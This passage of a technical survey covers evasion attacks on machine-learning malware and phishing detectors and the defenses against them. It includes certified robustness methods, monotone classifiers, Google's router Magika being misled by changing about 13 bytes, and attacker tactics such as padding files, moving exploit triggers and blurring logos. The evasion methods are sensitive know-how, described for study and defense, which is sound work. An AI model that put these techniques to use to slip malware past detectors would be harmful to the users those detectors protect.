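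*REPLICANT* reports figures for seven Android detectors that allow a related calculation. All its attacks insert real code, so the calculation compares weaker and stronger realizable attacks rather than attacks on feature vectors and attacks on apps. The table gives attack success rates with at most 20 queries per app. The attackers prepared on a model of the same type as the target but trained on different apps.

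| Detector | Learned attack | Greedy attack | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| Sec-SVM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| HCC | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |

Random insertion's ranking of the detectors correlates with the learned attack's at ρ = 0.82, while the greedy attack's correlates at only 0.43. Yet the greedy attack's average success rate is much closer to the learned attack's, at 77.7% compared with 62.6% for random insertion, so a test that better estimates success rates can still rank detectors less accurately. The greedy attack ranks them worse here because of one detector, RAMDA, which looks relatively robust to it but is the easiest of all for the learned attack. Without RAMDA, the greedy attack's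 ρ rises to 0.94 and random insertion's falls to 0.71. Seven detectors, several of them practically tied under the learned attack, are too few to decide which simpler attack ranks better.

Hardening appears to make rankings less reliable. The researchers hardened all seven detectors with the greedy attack and gave both attackers full access to them. The correlation (ρ) between the detectors' rankings under the greedy and learned attacks was then 0.21. HCC ranked fifth against the greedy attack, which evaded it 46.6% of the time, but second against the learned attack, which evaded it 25.7% of the time. For detectors hardened with the learned attack, ρ was 0.64.

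As with the Windows detectors that Salman and colleagues tested, files made to evade one Android detector are a weak test of another. Across all combinations of detectors in *REPLICANT*, apps that the learned attack made to evade one detector evaded another 43.3% of the time. When the attack could query the second detector and adjust, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. When the two detectors differed in model, features and training period, only 4.2% of the reused apps evaded DRMD, but the attack that could adjust evaded it 41.1% of the time.

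## What formal robustness guarantees cover

An attack that fails may simply have missed an evasion. A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated set of inputs contains no evasion at all. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define it as a guarantee that a classifier f gives the same answer throughout a neighborhood N(x) of an input x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

No attack that stays inside N(x) can change the classifier's verdict, including attacks nobody has invented yet. As with a feature-space test, the guarantee covers real malware only if N(x) contains the variants an attacker can make.

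A certificate applies to one file, so researchers report the share of test files that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For detectors that use features, the proof usually starts from the feature vector, so it offers no protection if an attacker makes the feature extractor miscount, as the custom attack on PDFrate did.

### Measuring changes to a PDF by subtree

Chen and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that a classifier still flags a malicious PDF however many pages from benign documents an attacker inserts. A limit on the number of changed features describes that attacker badly. Their detector uses 3,514 Hidost-type structural features. Changing everything under /Metadata alters at most 4 of them, while inserting pages can alter 1,195. A limit of 4 would exclude most page insertions, and a limit of 1,195 would let the attacker change any 1,195 features,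 about a third of the total.

The subtree distance between two PDF files is the number of subtrees directly below the catalog in which they differ. The paper's data has 42 such subtrees. Inserting one page or a thousand changes only /Pages, so the distance is 1 in both cases. Adding metadata as well makes it 2.

Each property limits the attacker to insertions or deletions within a certain number of subtrees. An attacker allowed to insert paths in one subtree can pick any of the 42 and add any combination of them. Many of the resulting vectors represent broken files, but the classifier still has to flag them all.

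### Training with verified bounds

To check a property, the software gives each feature a range of possible values. For insertions under /Pages, the feature for each missing path there can be 0 or 1, and all other features keep their values. The software then calculates the range of values that each layer of the neural network can produce. If the file still counts as malicious at the worst end of the final range, no insertion under /Pages can evade the network.

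Simple arithmetic on ranges overestimates what an attacker can do. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which reduces this error by tracking how each value depends on the inputs. The remaining error may prevent the software from certifying a file that no permitted attack can exploit, but it does not cause the software to certify a vulnerable file.

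Training then minimizes

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)) over all x̃ in D(x),

where L penalizes wrong answers, y is the correct label and D(x) is the set of vectors that the property allows. The software replaces the maximum with the upper bound from the interval analysis. Adversarial training uses the worst loss that an attack happens to find, which may be too low.

The table shows the share of malicious test files with a verified guarantee. The last two networks differ in whether training also covered insertions in all subtrees at once.

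| Network | False positive rate | Deletions in one subtree | Insertions in one subtree | Deletions in two subtrees | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarially retrained | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Verified, one subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Verified, one subtree and anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

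The paper's headline figure of 92.27% is the average of the first three guarantees for the one-subtree network.

Attack tests and formal proofs can give very different estimates of robustness. On the adversarially retrained network, a gradient attack restricted to insertions in one subtree failed on 84.6% of the malicious files, but the verification software could not certify any file as safe from such insertions. The share that is safe is therefore between 0 and 84.6%. For the verified one-subtree network, the same two methods put that share between 91.86% and 99.97%.

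The networks with guarantees were somewhat less accurate on harmless files. Of the 2,698 benign test files, the ordinary network flagged about 2, the one-subtree network 15 and the broader one 51. Even the one-subtree network's false positive rate of 0.56% is well above the 0.1% that Joyce and colleagues consider the limit for many detection tasks.

The one-subtree guarantee covers inserting pages from a harmless document, but not inserting pages and metadata together. It also doesn't cover a deletion in one subtree followed by an insertion in another, because each certificate starts from the original file and the file left after the deletion may not have its own certificate. None of the guarantees cover reverse mimicry, because it starts from a harmless document. Of the 250 working files that Chen and colleagues made this way, the one-subtree network caught none and the broader network caught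 50.8%.

### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature's value rises, so an attacker can't evade detection by adding features to a malicious file it already flags. Unlike the subtree guarantees, this one needs no separate calculation for each file.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues tested the idea on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal. They kept only features that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction, about 100,000 of the original 200,000. They kept imported libraries because malware can import a library without using it but usually can't drop one that it needs. They removed the internet addresses that a program contacts because an attacker can change them at will. They reversed the digital signature features, so that each is 1 when a given trusted company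 has *not* signed the program. Removing a signature then raises the feature, and only obtaining one lowers it.

At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference comes from discarding features and how much from the monotone constraint.

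Incer and colleagues also combined the monotone and ordinary classifiers, flagging a program if either one did. Averaged over their five test periods, the combination detected about 75% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The guarantee against additions covers only the 56% of malware that the monotone classifier caught.

Microsoft has used monotone models in this supplementary role in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but one of them blocks malware that the others miss on an average of 200,000 devices a month. That figure doesn't separate out the attacks that relied on added harmless content. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a trusted digital signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures, so signing the file could not help it evade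 them. With the features that Incer and colleagues chose, the guarantee covers importing unused libraries but not adding a signature from one of the listed companies, because the signature would lower the value of a feature.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of a running program, so each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Adding harmless activity therefore can't make a detected program pass as benign, but the guarantee doesn't cover malware that reaches its goal with fewer suspicious actions.

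### Designing the features along with the classifier

Gimenez and colleagues also designed the feature mapping to keep an attacker's edits from lowering feature values. They chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and of imported functions, along with signs of tampering such as a removed signature. The guarantee assumes the attacker lacks the malware's source code, so it covers adding useless sections with an off-the-shelf tool but not using the source code to remove an imported function.

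Conversely, every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. The proof constructs this processing from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't show how to build a robust detector.

Their second system, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns weighted sums that none of the observed edits can lower, and a monotone network scores the results. Because the layer is linear, a series of such edits can't lower its outputs either. The guarantee holds only if training includes the feature changes from every edit available to the attacker. ERDALT had 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from, and Gimenez and colleagues call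 it only "empirically robust".

They ran eight attacks, for up to a minute each, on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Programs that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 40 designed | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 designed | 0.762 | 100% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 0.874 | 71.5% |
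| ERDALT | EMBER | 0.930 | 96.0% |

With the designed features, the monotone constraint lowered the AUC by 0.161 to 0.762 and prevented evasion for only two more of the 200 programs. Most of the measured robustness came from the features. The constraint also protects against untested attacks, but the drop in AUC is very large for that benefit. EMBER, the standard feature set for Windows programs, includes features whose values fall when an attacker adds content. A monotone model therefore has no guarantee on EMBER, and the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one.

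### Certificates for edits to raw bytes

For detectors that read a program's bytes directly, a certificate can cover edits to the file itself. The RS-Del method of Huang and colleagues measures these edits by Levenshtein distance in bytes. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, classifies what remains with a neural network, and combines the results by vote.

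The guarantee follows from the chance that the deletions remove all traces of an edit. If an attacker substitutes r bytes, random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ. In those cases the original and the edited file leave the same remains and get the same vote. Even if all the other votes turned in the attacker's favor, the share of malicious votes would be at least

μ − (1 − pʳ),

where μ is the share for the original file. Suppose the vote is unanimous (μ = 1) and p is 99.5%. After 128 substitutions, the bound is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, which is still a majority. It drops below half at 139. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds when the edits include insertions and deletions. Because they estimate μ from a random sample of copies, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

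With p at 99.5%, the detector was 96.5% accurate on unmodified files, compared with 98.9% without the deletions. It was correct and certified against any 128 byte edits on 91% of files. Raising p to 99.9% increased the median certified distance from 137 to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. Shifting the voting threshold instead raised the median for malicious files to 578 bytes with almost no change in either error rate. This made the certificates for benign files smaller, but attackers have little reason to alter those files.

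Newer work extends these methods, but not yet to large edits of real programs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the input. On text, this increased the median number of inputs in the certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude. But such counts grow very quickly with distance. Around a 10 KB program, a radius of 128 bytes already covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, and another 30 orders of magnitude would extend the radius by only six or seven bytes.

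In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) return to feature vectors. Their target is metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code while keeping its function. They divide EMBER's 2,381 features into groups of about 50, randomly set a fifth of the groups to zero, add noise to some of the rest, and take a majority vote over 50 such copies. The certificate covers only a limited distance in feature space, so it does not cover a rewrite that moves the vector further, even if the malware still functions the same way.

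Giri and colleagues also list DRSM, a 2023 method that certifies byte-reading detectors against changes to one continuous stretch of a file. It classifies separate windows of the file, so a change of this kind can affect only the windows it touches. The certificate covers overwriting a single block if the block is short enough, but not edits scattered across the file.

### Small certified sets and the attacker's costs

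*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) objects to RS-Del on the grounds that 128 bytes is far less than many attackers change. Huang and colleagues' own tests support this objection. Each pair of success rates in the table is for two collections of malware.

| Attack | Median edit | Success without smoothing | Success against RS-Del |
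|---|---|---|---|
| HField, edits header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| HDOS, edits unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Disp, moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Slack, fills unused gaps | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| GAMMA, appends parts of benign programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

A 128-byte certificate covers typical edits by the two header attacks, which almost never worked against the unprotected detector. The attacks that did work changed far more than 128 bytes, and smoothing reduced their success in some cases and increased it in others. The smoothed detector in this test deleted only 97% of bytes, which limits its certificates to 22 bytes, too few to cover even the typical HDOS edit. The certificates rule out more effective small edits that nobody has found yet, but these results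 don't suggest that such edits seriously threaten this detector.

Defenders of certificates reply that a guarantee can be useful by making evasion harder, even if it doesn't stop every attack. Incer and colleagues describe this as their goal. Chen and colleagues measured the effect with their improved version of EvadeML, which none of their properties restricted. Evading the ordinary network took at most 2 edits per seed, compared with up to 6 for the adversarially retrained network and up to 43 for the verified one-subtree network. The proof-based training therefore made evasion harder than retraining on the same kinds of edit did, although the verified network's higher false positive rate may account for part of the difference.

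The attack still evaded the one-subtree network with every seed. A second version, which spread its edits across different subtrees, lowered the median number of edits from 11 to 8. An attacker with automated tools can easily make a few dozen edits, and the time spent searching matters more. The broader network did better by that measure, since an attack designed for it had still failed on 44% of the seeds after three weeks.

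A large certified set doesn't ensure that a classifier is hard to evade, though. Chen and colleagues also trained monotone PDF classifiers, and the one they attacked had a guarantee against insertions of any size for 99.04% of malicious files. They then moved the exploit from one trigger in the document to another, for example from the action that runs on opening to one attached to a page. This removes some paths and adds others, so the guarantee, which covers only insertions, doesn't apply. A single move evaded the classifier with about 70% of the seeds.

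## From a tested classifier to a deployed system

In the experiments and proofs so far, the classifier received every test file directly. In a deployed system, other software decides which files reach the classifier, which parts of a file it reads and what happens after it gives a score. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a machine learning model is only one component of such a system, and that a successful attacker has to get past all the components.

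A laboratory figure for evasion robustness can be too high or too low for the deployed system. The table shows which is usually the case for each of seven features of deployment.

| What deployment adds | The laboratory figure is usually | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and rules | Too pessimistic | They may block a file that evades the classifier |
| Routing between scanners | Too optimistic | The file may never reach the classifier that researchers tested |
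| Preprocessing | Either | It can undo an attacker's edits, or keep part of the file from the model |
| Secret parameters | Too pessimistic | Many laboratory attackers have full access to the model |
| Limited feedback | Too pessimistic | Many laboratory attackers see a score for every variant they try |
| Strict false positive limits | Too optimistic | A higher threshold lets more malware through |
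| Retraining and changing data | Either | Retraining can spoil a prepared attack, but detection falls as files change |

### Layers and routes

Facebook's defense against spam has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company, Meta. The first checks for automated activity, the second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, and the third checks for unusual behavior, such as acting much faster than ordinary users. Only the fourth classifies the content of a post, the task that most research papers study. An earlier layer may therefore stop a spammer whose picture would fool the content classifier.

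The layers also limit what an attacker can learn. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The first layer stops rapid, repeated queries. EvadeML needs a score for every variant it tries, so it would be very hard to use against a system like this.

Simple arithmetic shows how a router changes the picture. Let s be the share of malicious files that get past signatures and rules, m the share that an attacker manages to send to the wrong scanner, w the share that the wrong scanner misses, and r the share that the right scanner misses. If these chances are independent, the share of malicious files that reach the user is

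s × [m·w + (1 − m)·r].

Suppose a PDF scanner misses only 4% of attacks (r = 0.04), other scanners miss 90% of malicious PDFs (w = 0.9), and there are no earlier layers (s = 1). If the router never makes a mistake, 4% of malicious PDFs get through. If an attacker can mislead the router 90% of the time, 81% get through, and even a perfect PDF scanner would barely change that. With the same router, only about 8% get through if signatures and rules in earlier layers stop 90% of the files.

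The last figure holds only if the attacker does not choose files to get past the earlier layers. Signatures match known malware, so in their study of Gmail, Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker can evade them with a file that no earlier campaign has used. If signatures were the only earlier layer, s would be close to 1 for such an attacker.

Salman and colleagues also tested their three Windows malware detectors in combination. One of the three is a neural network, and an attack on it cut its detection rate on 606 malicious programs from 75.7% to 39.8%. The detection rate for a majority vote of the three fell less, from 94.4% to 76.4%. Flagging a program if any detector flagged it kept the rate at 98.7%, but this rule also flagged 40 of 101 unmodified harmless programs, while the majority vote flagged one.

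The fingerprint tool's database contained the original versions of the test programs, so its task was to recognize altered copies of known files. It would contribute much less against new malware.

False alarms also add up across detectors. If three detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless files and rarely flag the same ones, a system that blocks a file on any single alarm has a false positive rate near 0.3%. To keep the total at 0.1%, its operators would have to set each detector's threshold higher than the one that gave 0.1% when that detector was tested alone.

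### Misleading Gmail's router

The router that Nasr and colleagues attacked was Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Google had reported that Magika improved the F1 score for file-type identification by 12% over earlier rule-based tools and let specialized scanners examine 11% more files. Its developers acknowledged that they had not designed it to resist attack. Gmail adopted it because it did better on ordinary files.

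Google had also published Magika as open-source software, with the same parameters Gmail was using. An attacker could therefore compute gradients for the production model without access to Google's systems. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. A few changes in those places can change the classification, however large the file is.

The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. They took 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognized, and searched for the byte changes that most harmed its classification. Changing five bytes made it misclassify 90% of the files. Five bytes are about 0.3% of what the model reads, comparable to the changes used in attacks on other kinds of model, but they may be a tiny fraction of the whole file.

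They then required the altered file to remain valid. For seven common formats, including PDF, Office documents and JavaScript, they restricted the attack to bytes that don't affect how the file works. It eventually succeeded on every format, and 13 bytes were enough for a 90% success rate, so the simplified attack had pointed to a real weakness. The two experiments used different mixes of file types, so the rise from five bytes to 13 doesn't measure exactly how many more bytes the attack needs when files must remain valid.

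This was a favorable case for a simplified attack, of the kind Pierazzi and colleagues' corollary covers, because the search used only features that an attacker can change freely. These features are bytes, and in most common binary formats an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 of them near the start of the file. The claim that the altered files still work rests mostly on this construction, because Nasr and colleagues ran only the files from their Gmail demonstration in isolated environments.

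### What the Gmail demonstration required

The 90% figures are only for misleading Magika, the router, not for getting malware through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues report one proof of concept for the full pipeline. With Gmail's permission, they sent an altered malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it.

The demonstration depended on several conditions. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already failed to detect, so that known signatures would not stop it. They gave the attachment no file extension, because Gmail blocks some extensions outright and appeared to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The file also had to pass Gmail's other file-type checks. After delivery, it opened normally on one version of Linux, but a file without an extension may not open on other systems, and some recipients would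 hesitate to try.

A test of Magika alone would therefore have made Gmail look weaker than it was, because a rule that checks the file extension protected ordinary PDF attachments from the 13-byte attack on the classifier. But testing only the PDF scanner would have been too optimistic, since it would have assumed that every malicious PDF reaches the scanner. There is no attack success rate for the whole pipeline, so the size of either error is unknown.

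### Secret parameters and substitute models

After the attack, the researchers looked for a private version of Magika that would resist attacks prepared on the public one. In these tests, the attacker knows the private model's general design and has similar training data, but does not know the model's parameters. The attacker can train substitute models, find changes that fool them, and hope that the same changes fool the private model.

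| What differs in the private model | Result against attacks built on substitutes |
|---|---|
| Parameters, after retraining from a new random start | 35% success with 10 bytes changed and one substitute, approaching a direct attack with many |
| Network architecture | Lower success with one substitute, rising as the attacker trains more varied ones |
| Which bytes of the file it reads | Above 90% success when the attacker trains up to 4,096 substitutes |
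| Adversarial training | Near 100% success once the attacker changes more bytes than the training allowed for |
| Gradients, which training makes unlike the public model's | Lower success at first, rising as the attacker trains substitutes the same way |
| Input scrambled with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes changed and 512 substitutes |

Secrecy alone gave limited protection, because an attacker could overcome it with more computing power. A laboratory result that assumes full access to the model therefore overstates the threat from an attacker with one substitute model, but may be nearly right for an attacker with hundreds.

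Adversarial training assumed a limit on how many bytes an attacker would change, and an attacker could exceed it. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the limit was 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it was 15. Nasr and colleagues considered even a small drop unacceptable in a service with so many users.

The scrambling defense applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block of the input before the model processes it. A substitute model trained with a different key receives a differently scrambled file, so changes that fool it are much less likely to fool the private model. Each additional round made the model less accurate, and full encryption would destroy the patterns it uses. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed this defense in Gmail, and the researchers report that their attacks no longer work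 there.

The 20% figure covers only attacks prepared on other models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the key and parameters, or with a large budget for querying the real system, could do better. Changing many bytes at random also sometimes misled the defended model, so some of the 20% may be ordinary errors rather than successful transfers. Attackers can also get more feedback from a mail service than from Facebook's system, since anyone with a second account can see whether a message arrives. The defense achieves its stated aim of making the router a less attractive target.

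### Research copies of a deployed PDF detector

Gmail's case is unusual because the public and production models were identical. Research on deployed detectors more often uses a stand-in. Tong and colleagues, for example, hardened the Mimicus copy of PDFrate, which has 135 of the original's 202 features and uses a support vector machine instead of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The robustness figures for PDFrate in that experiment therefore describe the copy.

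*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, the study that produced Mimicus, tested how well such copies predict the behavior of the deployed classifier. In 2014, PDFrate was a public website that scored any PDF with three models. Šrndić and Laskov attacked only the model trained on the Contagio archive, because they could obtain the same training data. They used 100 malicious files from that data, and the live service had given 97 of them the maximum score of 100%.

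The study compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. All of them knew the 135 published features and could change 68 of them, though they could only increase about half of those. Some also had the training data, the learning algorithm or both. Each attacker prepared files offline and submitted only the finished ones. The median PDFrate score fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack. In five of the six attacks, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. PDFrate's developers had not set a threshold, so the number of evasions depends on where a user would set one.

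Extra knowledge helped the attacker only a little. An attacker who knew only the features reached a median of 33%, while one who also had the data and the algorithm reached 28%, so hiding the algorithm would have done little to protect this detector.

The copies sometimes predicted the live service's scores accurately and were sometimes badly wrong. A random forest trained on PDFrate's own data gave the attack files a median score of 29%, and the live service gave them 28%, even though the copy lacked a third of the features. When Šrndić and Laskov trained the copy on other PDFs, it gave a new set of attack files a median of 18%, but the live service gave them 37%. A support vector machine predicted the live scores even less well. The attack designed for it moved every file far into the region the copy classified as benign, but many files still received substantial scores from the live service.

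In these cases the copy made the live detector look easier to evade than it was, which shows that two detectors that agree on ordinary files can disagree under attack. It doesn't follow that Tong and colleagues' figures for PDFrate are also too pessimistic, because hardening changes the model and EvadeML works differently. The 67 unpublished features might add more evidence of malice or more weaknesses, and a test on the copy can't show which.

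The same study contains an early comparison between a simplified attack and real files. PDFrate's developers had simulated an attacker who replaces the values of the most important features with random values typical of harmless PDFs. This attack sharply reduced accuracy in feature space. When Šrndić and Laskov built the files, it had almost no effect beyond the first one or two features, because only five of the ten most important features could be altered and changing one disturbed others. The simulation also left out the study's own mimicry attack, and a detector trained against the simulated attack was less than 10% accurate on files from the mimicry attack.

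The live PDFrate lacked most of the features listed in the table at the start of this section. It gave exact scores to anyone, its model stayed the same, and it had no other layer in front of it. An attack's success against it is therefore good evidence that the attack would work on a similarly exposed classifier, but weak evidence that it would work on a mail gateway.

### False alarm limits and live data

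A study of malicious Python packages measures most clearly how a hardening result changes with live data. Programmers download Python software from PyPI, a public collection to which attackers also upload packages that steal data or run hidden commands. PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, trained a detector on a research collection of about 6,500 packages. Their realizable attack rewrites a package's code so that it looks different but does the same thing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of malicious test packages before the attack and 24.3% after it. Adversarial training on rewritten packages raised the detection rate under attack to 86.8%, with no loss on unmodified packages.

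They then ran both versions on every release with source code that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, 122,398 in all. The hardened detector found 246 of 354 known malicious releases, and the original found 242. The hardened version's advantage, more than 60 percentage points in the laboratory, was only about one point here. Both detection rates, 69% and 68%, were also much lower than on the research collection, and each version raised 1,210 false alarms, about five for every correct one.

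Even the gain of four depended on how the researchers chose the training mix. They trained ten versions on 10% to 100% of the available rewritten packages and picked the best using this same live data. The other nine found fewer malicious releases than the original detector, and the version trained on all the rewritten packages found only 146.

A later period of 37 days provides a fairer test, because the researchers had already fixed the mix. At the same false positive rate, the number of malicious releases found, out of 216, was:

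| Training data | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Research collection | 147 | 153 |
| Research collection and the earlier live data | 167 | 180 |

Hardening helped in both rows, but newer data helped more. When a detector's main problem is that packages have changed since its training, robustness measured on the old collection is too optimistic, whichever attack is used. In the *REPLICANT* experiments, updates with ordinary malware weakened hardening, but here hardening and new data worked well together.

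The false positive limit mattered even more. A rate of 1% meant about 21 false alarms a day on PyPI, so Montaruli and colleagues set their final detector to 0.1%. At that setting, it raised about two false alarms and found an average of 2.48 malicious releases a day. Over 37 days that comes to about 92 of the 216 malicious releases, or 43%, compared with 83% at the looser setting. The stricter detector therefore misses more than half of malicious releases even when attackers make no attempt to evade it. Researchers would need to repeat most of the robustness tests in this literature at such a setting before anyone could apply the results to a public repository.

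A company that checks only the packages it uses can choose a different false positive rate. In a second trial, the same detector monitored 1,596 packages at a nominal false positive rate of 10% and produced only 1.24 false alarms a day for review. The same trained model would therefore have different robustness for the two users.

### How real attackers evade detectors

Most of the attacks in this report use a detector's gradients or repeated queries. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely work this way, because simpler methods succeed. They examined a commercial detector that uses a web page's appearance to catch phishing, in which a fake page imitates a real company's to steal passwords. In July 2022, it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers reviewed about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate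 attempts to confuse the detector.

The attackers used old, easy methods that require no knowledge of the model. They blurred the company's logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20, and altered the style of the company's name on 25. On some pages they left out the logo or the name.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made these pages, because a change found by calculation can look like a lucky guess. Their sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain, whereas an attacker who optimizes against a model usually tries to make it confident in the wrong answer. The detector would have labeled pages that fooled it this way as harmless, so the analysts would never have seen them.

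The economic argument doesn't depend on this sample. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Researchers seldom measure such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human labor, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides (2023).

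The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12.

Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers choose the easiest method, but argue that using gradients is sometimes the easiest. Disguising malware from a specialized scanner takes skill and time, but an attacker needs only standard software and a few bytes to mislead a small router whose parameters are published. The Gmail study shows that such an attack was possible in a major production system, though not that criminals used it. Publishing a model's parameters, or using a public model inside a private product, changes the relative difficulty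 of attacks, on which the economic argument depends.

Evidence from 2025 still suggests that attackers mainly use simple methods. Of the 254 malicious PyPI releases that Montaruli and colleagues' two detectors found in the 80-day period, 66 (26%) used any of the disguises covered by their attack, and only 31 combined more than one. That largely explains why hardening helped so little on live data. The true share of disguised packages could be higher, because the count excludes releases that both detectors missed, and a disguise that fooled every scanner and reviewer would not appear in any list of known malware.

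For network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further. It argues that outsiders have neither the gradients nor the ability to query such a system and that blind changes to traffic are the practical threat, so resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit. Like *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), it relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that gradient attacks are absent in practice, so it adds no new observations of attackers.

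A weakness can also be real even if attackers don't use gradients. A gradient is one way to search for an evasion, and the evasion works equally well for someone who finds it by guessing. An attacker who pads malware with harmless content because the trick worked last year may produce the same variant that a researcher's software would compute. If a detector misses a working malware file, the rarity of gradient attacks suggests that fewer such files will appear, but that is a poor reason to leave the failure unfixed when simple edits can also produce them.
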